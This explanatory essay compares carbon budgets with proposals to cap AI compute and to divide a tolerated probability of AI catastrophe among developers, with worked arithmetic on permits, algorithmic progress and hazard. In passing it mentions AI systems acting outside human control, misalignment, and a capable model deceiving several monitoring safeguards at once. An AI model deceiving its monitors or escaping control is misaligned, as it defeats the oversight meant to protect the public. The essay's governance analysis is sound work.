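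The 1.75°C budget of 2.5 GtCO2 would last until 2033 if German emissions fell in a straight line from 2025. If they followed the path that the SRU derives from the Climate Change Act, the budget would run out in 2030, fifteen years before the target date for climate neutrality. The SRU concludes that the Act is incompatible even with 1.75°C. A government could avoid that conclusion by choosing a larger share of the global budget. The SRU calculates that a share 25% larger than Germany's population share would leave 4.8 GtCO2, enough for a straight-line decline until 2040. The SRU asks the government to state which share it considers fair and why.

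In 2022 Brigitte Knopf and Oliver Geden proposed leaving the question of shares open. Germany would only add up the emissions its targets allow and discuss the total when countries review their collective progress. That would make the total visible without committing anyone to a share. But if every country did the same and the totals exceeded the global budget, somebody would still have to settle each country's share to decide who should cut more.

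The Act still sets yearly limits rather than a total for the years up to neutrality. Since an amendment in 2024, the government has to take further measures only if projections show emissions above those limits two years in a row. If Germany emits more than its targets allow between 2030 and 2040, the amended Act does not deduct the excess from what it may emit after 2040, whereas a budget would.

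## Proposals to cap computing power as a stand-in for AI risk

Carbon budgets are workable because they limit tonnes of CO2, which governments can count, rather than temperature, which they cannot set. Some proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar substitution. Proponents worry that advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting outside human control. Nobody can measure the chance of that directly, so they propose limiting compute, the computing work used to train or run an AI system, which can be measured.

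Developers create a large AI model through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers over several months. They measure the amount of computation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its successor GPT-4, ten thousand times as much. Models have so far improved reliably when developers used more compute and more data, so the compute used in a run is a rough guide to the model's abilities.

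The compute for a training run is known before the run starts. Regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct, but as Belfield explains, developers often find out what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen a copy. Governments have therefore used compute mainly as a trigger, requiring developers who plan a run above some threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, to report it and test the model. A cap would go further and limit total compute.

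Climate scientists can convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget because the warming per tonne of CO2 emitted, known as the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), stays nearly constant. A cap on computing power would resemble a carbon budget only if each unit of compute added about the same risk, regardless of who used it or when.

### Permits for large training runs

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), by Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a scheme based on the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then cap the total compute these runs may use in a given period. Developers would obtain permits in units of compute and could trade them. A risk multiplier, based partly on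 independent evaluations, would raise or lower the number of permits a developer needs for each unit. Auditors would check at random, and penalties would escalate. The aim is to make compliance cheaper than evasion without monitoring every run as it happens.

Christoph gives no values for the multiplier, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the regulator issues permits for 10²⁷ FLOP a year and a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With a multiplier of 1, the run uses a tenth of the year's permits. The same run would need half as many permits if the developer had strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, and twice as many if the developer were careless and had a multiplier of 2.

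The cap then no longer fixes the total amount of compute. Developers could together use 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP if they all earned a multiplier of 0.5, but only 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they all had a multiplier of 2. The permits would measure something closer to estimated risk, with the multiplier converting compute into risk.

That makes the scheme more sensible, but the multiplier depends on subjective judgements about capabilities. Christoph hoped to avoid such judgements by regulating compute, a physical quantity, rather than capabilities. Someone also has to set the multiplier before the training run, when nobody can test the new model, so evaluators would have to go by the developer's security, plans and earlier models.

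Christoph warns against taking the comparison with carbon too far. "Compute is not harm", he writes, and he wants permits to be one layer among several, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses of AI. He compares permits to the rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Bank regulators also have to choose between what they can measure and what they care about, and banks look for ways around the measure.

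*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similar market, but its aims are to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and improve access for academics and smaller companies.

### Plan A's cap on chips and robots

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors, made a much more ambitious proposal in July 2026. In its Plan A scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course but doesn't predict it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, doubts that researchers will learn in time how to make such systems safe, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

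Plan A caps hardware, so it covers running models as well as training them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) quote its central passage in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Under the plan, countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and agree "to cap their total robot and compute production". Governments auction permits to build robots or compute, and companies can trade them freely. The revenue goes to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

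*Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, quotes the scenario's figures. Robot and compute production may grow at most fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000, and the dividend is $45,000. Rodriguez and Cox describe a tighter limit of one doubling a year, but the fourfold figure comes from the scenario's own text.

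Fourfold growth a year matches the current pace of growth in the cumulative compute devoted to leading AI models, which Growiec and colleagues report doubles every six months. The limit would therefore matter mainly in the scenario's world, where robots build factories that make more robots and growth would otherwise be even faster. Even on a low estimate of an H100's speed, 5 billion of them could perform about 10³¹ FLOP a year, ten thousand times the 10²⁷ FLOP that the largest training runs were approaching at the start of 2026.

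Plan A's cap works as a speed limit. The plan would also require developers to publish their algorithms, ban the most dangerous research, and almost completely halt increases in AI ability around 2035. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances much sooner, and it too combines limits on the scale of training with limits on research. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence.

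Countries also have to divide up any international cap. The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because no obvious rule balances American and Chinese interests. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has. Dividing a carbon budget raises the same choice between population and existing use, and physics did not resolve that choice for Germany.

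Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government, objects that a small elite would cap compute and robots and create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning profits that exist only because the state restricts supply. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the plan includes no central planner and that the public could inspect the evidence behind regulators' decisions. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge about rents. A permit that costs $200,000 is a scarcity rent, so the plan's defenders have to argue that the public receives it. Growiec and colleagues consider the arrangement equivalent to a tax on capital plus a basic income. They expect it to spread income more evenly, although a small group would still own the chips and robots.

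### A conversion factor that rises every year

Researchers keep finding better ways to train models, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute required for language models falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach in one year would take 3 × 10²⁶ the next year and 10²⁶ the year after.

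Under a fixed cap, the permitted compute therefore achieves more and more. After three years at 3x, the multiplication is:

**3 × 3 × 3 = 27**

A developer could use a given number of FLOP to do what would have taken 27 times as many at the start. AI researchers use the term "effective compute" for the number of FLOP adjusted for this efficiency gain.

More recent estimates are higher and much less certain. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated progress at about 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. The same month, MIRI's Technical Governance Team estimated 16x to 60x for catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match a level of capability falls once a leading model has reached it. The table applies each rate to a fixed cap and shows how far a regulator would have to lower the cap each year to keep effective compute constant.

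| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute after three years (start = 1) | Yearly cut needed to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (low end, Ho and colleagues 2025) | 1 | none |
| 3x (Ho and colleagues 2024) | 27 | 67% |
| 6x (central, Ho and colleagues 2025) | 216 | 83% |
| 16x (low end, catch-up) | 4,096 | 94% |
| 50x (high end, Ho and colleagues 2025) | 125,000 | 98% |
| 60x (high end, catch-up) | 216,000 | 98% |

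The last rows of the table are only arithmetic, and hardly anyone would forecast three years at such rates. But even the lowest positive rate would make a carbon budget useless. If TCRE tripled every year, 1,000 GtCO2 that caused 0.45°C of warming at the start would cause about 12°C three years later. The likely range of the real TCRE spans a factor of 2.3, and that uncertainty does not compound from year to year.

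The frontier rates are the better guide to how capable the largest permitted models become, while the catch-up rates matter for the threshold below which a run needs no permit. Suppose a leading developer uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold is 10²⁶. At 3x a year, a competitor matching that model a year later would need about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would still have to buy permits. At 16x to 60x a year, the competitor would need only 8 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would not need permits.

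Krier cites a finding that favours regulating compute. The research group Epoch AI found that algorithmic improvements became relatively less important from about 2018, as developers increased their use of compute more quickly. But this finding comes from a period of rapid growth in compute. If a cap stopped that growth, better algorithms would be the main way left to improve a model.

A cap could also raise or lower the rate itself, and it is hard to say which. A tight cap might slow researchers down, because they need compute to test new ideas and some ideas help only in very large runs. But a developer who cannot buy more compute has a stronger reason to use it well. Bornstein and Bedi point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched leading models at a fraction of the cost after American export controls had restricted China's supply of chips. They welcome this as evidence that scarcity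 encourages efficiency.

A steelmaker that responds to a carbon price by becoming more efficient emits less CO2 per tonne of steel, as the regulator intended, but an AI developer that responds to a compute price by becoming more efficient gets a more capable model out of each permit, which is a problem for a regulator trying to limit risk. Plan A tries to weaken this incentive by making companies publish their algorithms, since a company gains less from an improvement that its competitors can copy. Publication would also let regulators see how fast algorithms were improving. But it would make every improvement available to everyone with chips, including anyone running a secret project.

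Turning an AI risk ceiling, the highest probability of catastrophe that a society would tolerate, into a limit in FLOP also requires knowing how risk depends on effective compute. Better safeguards could make a capable model safer than a weaker one, and risk could jump when models first become able to do something particularly dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. Climate scientists can check TCRE against more than a century of emissions and warming, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. None of the estimates of algorithmic progress gives a risk per unit of effective compute.

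### One large run or ten small ones

Companies can trade carbon permits without changing the warming. With compute, a trade can change the risk even though the total stays the same.

Under the same cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten developers might each hold permits for a run of 10²⁶. If one of them buys the other nine developers' permits, it can train a single model with ten times as much compute as any of them could have used alone. There is evidence that larger runs produce more capable models, so that model could well have abilities that all ten smaller ones would lack. Christoph expects trading to direct scarce compute to its most valuable uses, and the most valuable use may be the largest run.

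Risk depends on how compute is divided, which a budget for total compute does not account for. Ten models are not necessarily safer than one, since ten developers then have to keep their models secure and may disagree about what is safe to release. A regulator could also limit the size of each run, or apply a higher multiplier to larger runs, but would then be regulating individual models as well as total compute.

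A similar difficulty is that Christoph's cap applies to a given period and presumably resets in the next one, even though the models from the previous period still exist. A carbon budget keeps running down from one period to the next because CO2 stays in the air.

### Running, copying and splitting

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the capabilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power that runs it, as well as from the model itself. A developer can run a finished model longer on a problem or run many copies at once, and neither adds to its training compute.

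Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average exchange with a model of half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, a company like OpenAI would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, which they round to 10²⁷, roughly the size of the largest training runs. Plan A's cap on hardware would cover this computation, which a cap on training alone would miss, but it would also restrict a great deal of harmless use, because a chip counts the same whether it helps with tax returns or a cyberattack.

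Neither kind of cap prevents copying. Training a model takes months of computing, but duplicating the file that contains it takes almost none. If a developer publishes that file or a thief steals it, other people can have the model without using any training permits. They still need chips to run it, so a hardware cap limits how many copies can run at once, but it cannot remove the copies people already have. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders.

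Developers could also evade the threshold by splitting a run into parts that each stay below it, which Christoph lists among the scheme's difficulties. A regulator can respond by adding up all the compute that contributes to a model, but has to decide what counts. For example, a developer might start from someone else's finished model, or use one model to write the training material for another.

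Someone could avoid large data centres entirely by linking huge numbers of ordinary computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers this barely feasible at present, since it would take 5–10% of the world's computers and even the Chinese government could not link that many secretly. If consumer hardware production seemed likely to roughly double, Plan A suggests extending the permits to consumer chips, redesigning those chips so that they cannot train AI, or both.

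Specialised chips are easier to track, but even a small number of untraced ones would matter more each year. If governments could trace 99% of the chips, the missing 1% would probably be negligible in the first year. But if better algorithms tripled what a chip could do each year, the missing chips would be as useful in a little over four years as the entire stock had been at the start. This assumes that one secret project controlled all the missing chips and kept up with the latest methods.

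### Measuring well and tightening the cap

Compute's main advantage is that people already count it. Christoph points out that cloud providers record and bill its use by the hour for each chip, and he considers it an even better measure than carbon. He has a point, since estimates of global CO2 emissions in 2025 are uncertain by about 7%, and a data centre's operator should be able to measure its compute with much less uncertainty.

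Belfield also expected regulators to have to deal with only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of good subject to nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He added that his case would weaken considerably if algorithms improved a lot or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

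However, counting chip-hours accurately is not enough to limit AI risk when the risk per chip-hour keeps changing. Climate scientists know emissions less exactly than an operator knows its chip-hours, but they can estimate how much warming a tonne of emissions will cause.

The usual reply is that regulators can lower a cap later. The European carbon market began with too many permits, and their price collapsed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and emissions in the industries it covers have since fallen by about 47%, according to Christoph. Similarly, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends a mechanism for updating any compute threshold.

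A compute cap would have to fall much faster than European emissions, which fell by 47% over roughly two decades. At 3x a year, a regulator would have to cut the cap by 67% every year just to keep it equally strict. The regulator would also have to choose the cut without knowing the rate. With a range from 1x to 50x, the right cut could be anywhere from zero to 98%, and developers would already have trained that year's models by the time better estimates arrived. The Carnegie Endowment also expects a regulator to find such updating difficult.

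Political pressure has been toward raising the threshold. Belfield says the 10²⁶ threshold should rise over time so that it still covers only a few of the largest systems. That makes sense for a rule meant to spare small developers, but if the aim is to hold risk constant, the threshold has to fall. A falling threshold would soon apply to universities and small companies, and a falling cap would leave expensive chips idle.

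A cap can still slow AI progress, which is a more modest aim than a budget's. Suppose compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or 1,728-fold over three years. If a cap froze compute and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the same increase would take 6.8 years, a delay of almost four years. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead, developers would reach the level they would have reached in three years without a cap 2.3 years late.

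A regulator can use a compute cap to delay superintelligence without knowing the risk per FLOP, only that more effective compute tends to mean more risk. Such a cap fits the aim of Plan A, which seeks ten more years to study AI systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. How much safer the world would be at the end depends on what researchers and governments did with those years.

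## Proposals to divide a permitted probability of AI catastrophe

A compute cap can slow AI development, but nobody can tell from the cap how high the risk is. Some researchers would instead have a society first set an AI risk ceiling, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe over a century. The ceiling becomes a risk budget if regulators can divide it among developers, systems or years, as the SRU divided the global carbon budget to find Germany's share.

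### The ceilings on offer

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm taken together. In their example, an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points, with X and Y left unspecified.

Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits of this kind. American aviation regulators allow a failure that prevents a safe landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. American regulators used to set the ceiling for rocket launches in three parts, with 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing,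 they replaced these with a single ceiling of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the ceiling as a budget that developers may "spend". A company that wants its models to write better code could allot more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other risks. One illustrative ceiling in the paper is a 10% chance per year that an AI model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If that ceiling covers all models together, it allows a 65% chance over ten years. If it applies separately to each of five developers, it allows a 41% chance in a single year. A ceiling therefore needs both a period and a rule about whose risks count towards it.

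Campos and colleagues would then translate the ceiling into things developers can test. In an example they label fictional, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, must be protected against theft well enough to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They acknowledge that such links are still difficult to establish.

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a January 2025 report by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is mainly about who should set the limit on risk. In the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, government agencies usually decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to prove that they stay below that level, while AI companies mostly set their own limits.

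Behrens and Özcan's nuclear figures also illustrate how a threshold differs from a budget. American operators must keep the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million per reactor-year. With about 100 reactors, the national risk could reach 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1% a century. If companies built another 100, the national risk could double without any operator breaking the rule. A national budget would shrink each reactor's share as companies built more.

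AI companies have not published even a threshold of this kind. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), no provider states its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk from misalignment, in which the model pursues aims its developers did not intend, only as "low", and a regulator cannot subtract a verbal rating from a numerical limit such as 1%.

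### Adding up probabilities

Tonnes of CO2 add up, but probabilities do not. If two developers each had a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total could not be 120%. For independent risks, the correct method is to multiply the chances of avoiding a catastrophe and subtract the result from 1:

**Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

For the two developers, this gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%.

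Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they provide a quantity that does add up. Statisticians call it the cumulative hazard, or here simply the hazard:

**Hazard = −ln(1 − p)**

A risk of 60% has a hazard of 0.916. Two such risks have a combined hazard of 1.833, and converting back with 1 − e^(−1.833) gives 84% again. A regulator who wants to divide a ceiling should therefore convert it into hazard, divide the hazard, and convert each share back into a probability.

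Suppose a society tolerates a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe over a century and has five developers:

| Step | Hazard | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for the century | 0.01005 | 1% |
| Divided by 100 years | 0.0001005 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Divided by five developers | 0.0000201 | about 2 in 100,000 |

Simple division would have given almost the same answer, because hazard and probability are nearly equal when both are small. The difference matters only for high ceilings, which few people would accept. With a ceiling of 50% over a century, each of the five developers could take a yearly risk of 0.139%, compared with 0.100% by simple division.

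The shares do not have to be equal. One developer could use the whole year's 1 in 10,000 if the other four stopped work. Regulators could also allow less risk now and more later. A sixth developer would reduce an equal share to about 1.7 in 100,000. As with carbon, the arithmetic limits the total but does not determine who deserves which share.

### From a global cap to a single system

The Delegation Risk framework, an online proposal for managing the risk of handing tasks to AI systems, copies carbon budgeting step by step. Its page *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* starts with an acceptable total risk for all AI, which it treats as a policy decision. Sectors such as healthcare and finance each receive a share of that total and divide it among organisations, which divide theirs among individual systems and components.

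The framework also adapts four rules for sharing out carbon:

| Rule | Carbon | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Past use | Large emitters receive more | Organisations that have deployed more AI receive more |
| Equal shares | The same amount per person | The same amount per AI system |
| Ability | Rich countries receive less | Teams with advanced safety methods receive less |
| Gradual change | From past use towards equal shares | From today's shares towards a rule based on principle |

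Some of these rules are no longer justified when applied to AI. Equal shares per person make sense for carbon because a country cannot double its population overnight, but with equal shares per AI system, a developer could double its risk budget by splitting one system into two. The rule based on ability gives poor countries more carbon because they need to develop. For AI, the same rule would let early-stage projects impose more risk on other people because those projects are less able to prevent harm.

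Organisations could trade risk budgets as in a carbon market, with a company that has strong safeguards selling its spare budget to one that needs a more capable system. Regulators would lower the total over time, and outside auditors would check the reported figures.

The framework's sample cap is in dollars per month. If that means expected loss, the probability of harm multiplied by its cost, it avoids the difficulty with adding probabilities, because expected losses add up even when the risks are connected. But such a cap would require putting a dollar value on human extinction, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion would count the same as a certain loss of $1 million. An organisation could therefore stay within its cap by preventing many small losses while accepting a slightly higher chance of an enormous one.

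The framework's overview, *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, calls for explicit rules for combining component risks. It cites the fault trees that nuclear engineers use, which are diagrams of how failures lead to an accident. If an accident requires both a pump and its backup to fail, and each fails once in 1,000 cases, engineers multiply the two probabilities and get 1 in a million. If either failure would be enough, they add them and get about 2 in 1,000. In *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical scheme for tracking AI risk, the total budget is the sum of separate budgets for data, hardware and models. Adding them fits the case where any one of the three could cause the harm, but a dangerous model can do nothing without hardware to run it, so the sum could count the same catastrophe twice.

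*Quantified Risk Budgeting* also recommends Euler allocation, a method from finance that divides a total risk into contributions that add up exactly to the total. For example, two unrelated investments with standard deviations of $3 million and $4 million have a combined standard deviation of $5 million, of which the method attributes $1.8 million to the first and $3.2 million to the second. Euler allocation requires a measure of risk that doubles when every holding doubles. Probability doesn't meet this requirement because it cannot exceed 100%, and hazard meets it only if the added risks are independent of the existing ones.

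### Shared causes and racing developers

AI developers use similar methods, so their risks are probably not independent. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe in a given year is 4.9%. If the risks all come from one flaw in a training method that all five developers use, the chance is 1%, because either all five systems fail or none does.

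A shared cause doesn't by itself push the total risk above the ceiling, because the total can never exceed the sum of the individual risks, here 5%, however closely they are connected. But each share no longer measures a risk that the developer can change alone. If a regulator cancelled one of the five companies' permits and the company closed, the risk from the common flaw would still be 1%. By contrast, a country that cuts its CO2 emissions reduces warming whatever other countries do.

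Racing is more dangerous because it raises each developer's risk. Suppose a company without competitors would test each model for a year and run a risk of 0.1%, but with four competitors it tests for a month and runs a risk of 0.5%. Going from one developer to five then raises the total risk from 0.1% to about 2.5%, a 25-fold increase. With carbon, a fifth emitting country does not change how much warming each tonne from the other four causes.

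Regulators also have to decide what baseline to compare a developer's risk with. Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' AI systems. They warn that if developers could include the risk they expect from competitors, each might act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

An invented example with very high risks shows how much the baseline matters. Three developers are trying to build a superintelligence, and each independently has an 80% chance of succeeding. A developer that succeeds has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe, and the first system built determines what happens to everyone.

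| Developers | Chance that someone succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully tell a regulator that its own project adds only 2.9 percentage points, since the other two would go ahead anyway. Together they would report 8.6 points of an 89.3% risk. A regulator could divide the full risk among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every possible order of arrival. It assigns each developer 29.8 points. This is a reasonable convention, but no measurement could confirm that 29.8 is a particular developer's true contribution.

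This overlap almost disappears when risks are small. With three independent risks of 1% each, the third still adds 0.98 percentage points to the total. Any ceiling a society would plausibly choose is in that range. The problem therefore arises mainly when the actual risk is far above the ceiling, which is also when a budget would matter most.

Limits on the risk each release adds can fail even when set low, because developers can add risk in many small steps. If ten developers each release a model every month and each release adds 0.1 percentage points to the existing risk, the total rises by about 12 points in a year. A ceiling on total risk would limit this rise, but a threshold for each release would not, because each addition is small.

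### Whether survival refills the budget

Last year's CO2 emissions are still warming the planet, but a danger that people survived last year may have left no lasting effect. A climber who returns unharmed from a risky route has lost nothing to that risk when she starts the next climb. By the same reasoning, a risk budget resets after every year without a catastrophe, and subtracting past risks from it would make the survivors too cautious.

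The reply is that the ceiling covers the whole century, as seen from its beginning. Suppose every year's government notes that nothing has happened, declares the full 1% available again, and uses it:

**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%**

Each government is right that past risks have done it no harm. But if governments take a 1% risk every year for 100 years, the total risk is 63%, not the 1% that was meant to be tolerated. Adding up the hazard shows this in advance, because 100 years at 0.01005 come to 1.005, a hundred times the hazard allowed by the ceiling.

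In his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to existential risks over humanity's entire future. These risks include extinction and any collapse or tyranny from which humanity could never recover. The forum post *What is existential security?* explains that even a very low yearly risk practically guarantees a catastrophe eventually if it stays constant. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of catastrophe is 63% over 10,000 years and more than 99.99% over 100,000. In a passage the post quotes, Ord therefore calls for "a strict risk budget" over our entire future, with the risk falling from century to century. If the risk were 1% this century and halved in each century after that, the total would never exceed about 2%.

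The objection is still right about past mistakes. Suppose a reckless developer takes a risk of 0.5% in one year, fifty times the yearly allowance for all developers together, and nothing happens. If the developer had emitted too much CO2 instead, later emitters would have to emit less to compensate. But the survivors no longer face that 0.5%, and cutting their own risks further would not undo it. They have good reason to punish the developer to deter others, but not to deduct the 0.5% from later allowances.

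Years without a catastrophe can also be evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared. Suppose there is a 10% chance that current AI methods are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe in 10% of developer-years, and a 90% chance that they pose no such danger. Each developer's risk in the first year is then 1%. If five developers work for ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that the methods are dangerous falls from 10% to below 0.1%. A regulator could then reasonably relax the limits for systems of the same kind, but ten safe years with today's models would be much weaker evidence about the safety of far more capable ones.

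Some AI risk accumulates the way CO2 does. If a company publishes a model that can help people make biological weapons, copies will remain in circulation and add to the hazard every year until defences improve. A regulator would have to deduct this continuing hazard from each later year's allowance before giving anyone a new share.

### What the experts' estimates would allow

A developer can be held to a 2 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe only if someone can estimate its risk to roughly that precision. Climate scientists face a similar problem in estimating TCRE, the warming per tonne of CO2 emitted, but its likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C per 1,000 GtCO2 spans a factor of only 2.3.

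In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Measured as hazard, the top of that range is 23 times the median. Kauk also reports that estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in prediction, differ from those of experts in the field by roughly a factor of ten.

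The survey's range describes how much people disagree, unlike TCRE's, which describes uncertainty about a physical quantity after scientists have weighed the evidence. But a regulator would have no better figure to start from, and the choice of estimate would determine the whole policy. If the ceiling were 1%, the researchers' median of 5% would already exceed it, leaving nothing to divide among developers, while an estimate of 0% would make a budget unnecessary. The comparison is rough because the survey question has no time limit.

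Estimates from prominent individuals do not narrow the range much. Scher and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who gave a figure of 20%.

AI models agree with each other far more closely. When Kauk put the same question to 241 of them, the median was 10% and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. This narrow range gives a regulator little evidence about the risk, since the models have probably learned from the same published polls and opinions, as Kauk points out.

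Breaking the risk into categories does not solve the problem either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 5% for all 24, even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. If each risk were 5% and independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. This is not a forecast, because the categories clearly overlap. For example, a misaligned model could also carry out a cyberattack. To combine the categories, a regulator would need to know how much they overlap, which is even harder to estimate than the individual risks.

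Waiting for a track record would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that a developer's yearly risk is at most 2 in 100,000, a regulator would need about 150,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, which would take five developers 30,000 years.

Engineers avoid this wait by calculating the risk of a whole system from the risks of its parts, and regulators may need only an upper limit rather than an exact figure. Suppose a developer starts from a risk of 1% and each added safeguard halves it. If the safeguards fail independently, nine of them would bring the risk down to about 2 in 100,000. But a model capable enough to deceive one monitoring system might deceive all nine, and the risk would then stay close to 0.5%.

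Errors also multiply along a chain of steps. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon, so that no assessor can easily steer the final result. If the assessors give each of five steps a 10% chance of success, the estimated chance of a successful attack is 1 in 100,000. If the true figure for each step is 20%, the true chance is 32 times as high.

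Koessler and colleagues would let probability ceilings inform decisions but not determine them. AI risks are hard to estimate because there have been few incidents to learn from, researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. A strict ceiling would also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues would mainly use ceilings to help choose capability thresholds, the abilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards, because developers can test for abilities much more reliably than they can estimate risks.

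Using an uncertain estimate of the permitted probability to set capability thresholds is sensible, but it loses most of the advantages of a budget. A company that stays below a threshold has not used a known fraction of the permitted probability, so regulators cannot tell how much remains for other companies.

### How radiation protection divides a limit

Radiation regulators divide a risk ceiling among independent companies. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that members of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all planned sources together, not counting medical treatment and natural radiation. The sievert measures radiation dose, weighted by the harm it does to the body. Regulators set a lower dose constraint for each source, commonly 0.3 millisieverts a year or less, so that several sources together stay within the limit. Someone who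 lives near three such sources would receive at most 0.9 millisieverts a year from them.

Behind the dose limit is a probability. The Commission estimates the risk of serious harm, mostly cancer, at about 5.5% per sievert, so the limit corresponds to:

**0.001 sieverts × 5.5% per sievert = 0.0055%, or 5.5 in 100,000**

The 5.5% serves the same purpose as TCRE. It comes largely from decades of health records of survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Scientists still debate whether risk remains proportional to dose at very low doses, but regulators accept the assumption because it makes doses from different sources comparable.

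The operators measure what they release, calculate the dose to people living nearby, and compare it with their constraint, without ever having to estimate a probability of cancer. Inspectors can repeat the measurements. A person's doses from separate plants also add up, and opening a second plant does not make the first one release more.

AI developers have no equivalent of the dose. They can report how much compute they used or how well a model did on a test, but nobody knows what probability of catastrophe corresponds to either figure. If two models each score 60% on a hacking test, a regulator also cannot add the scores and compare the total with a limit, because 120% would not measure anything.
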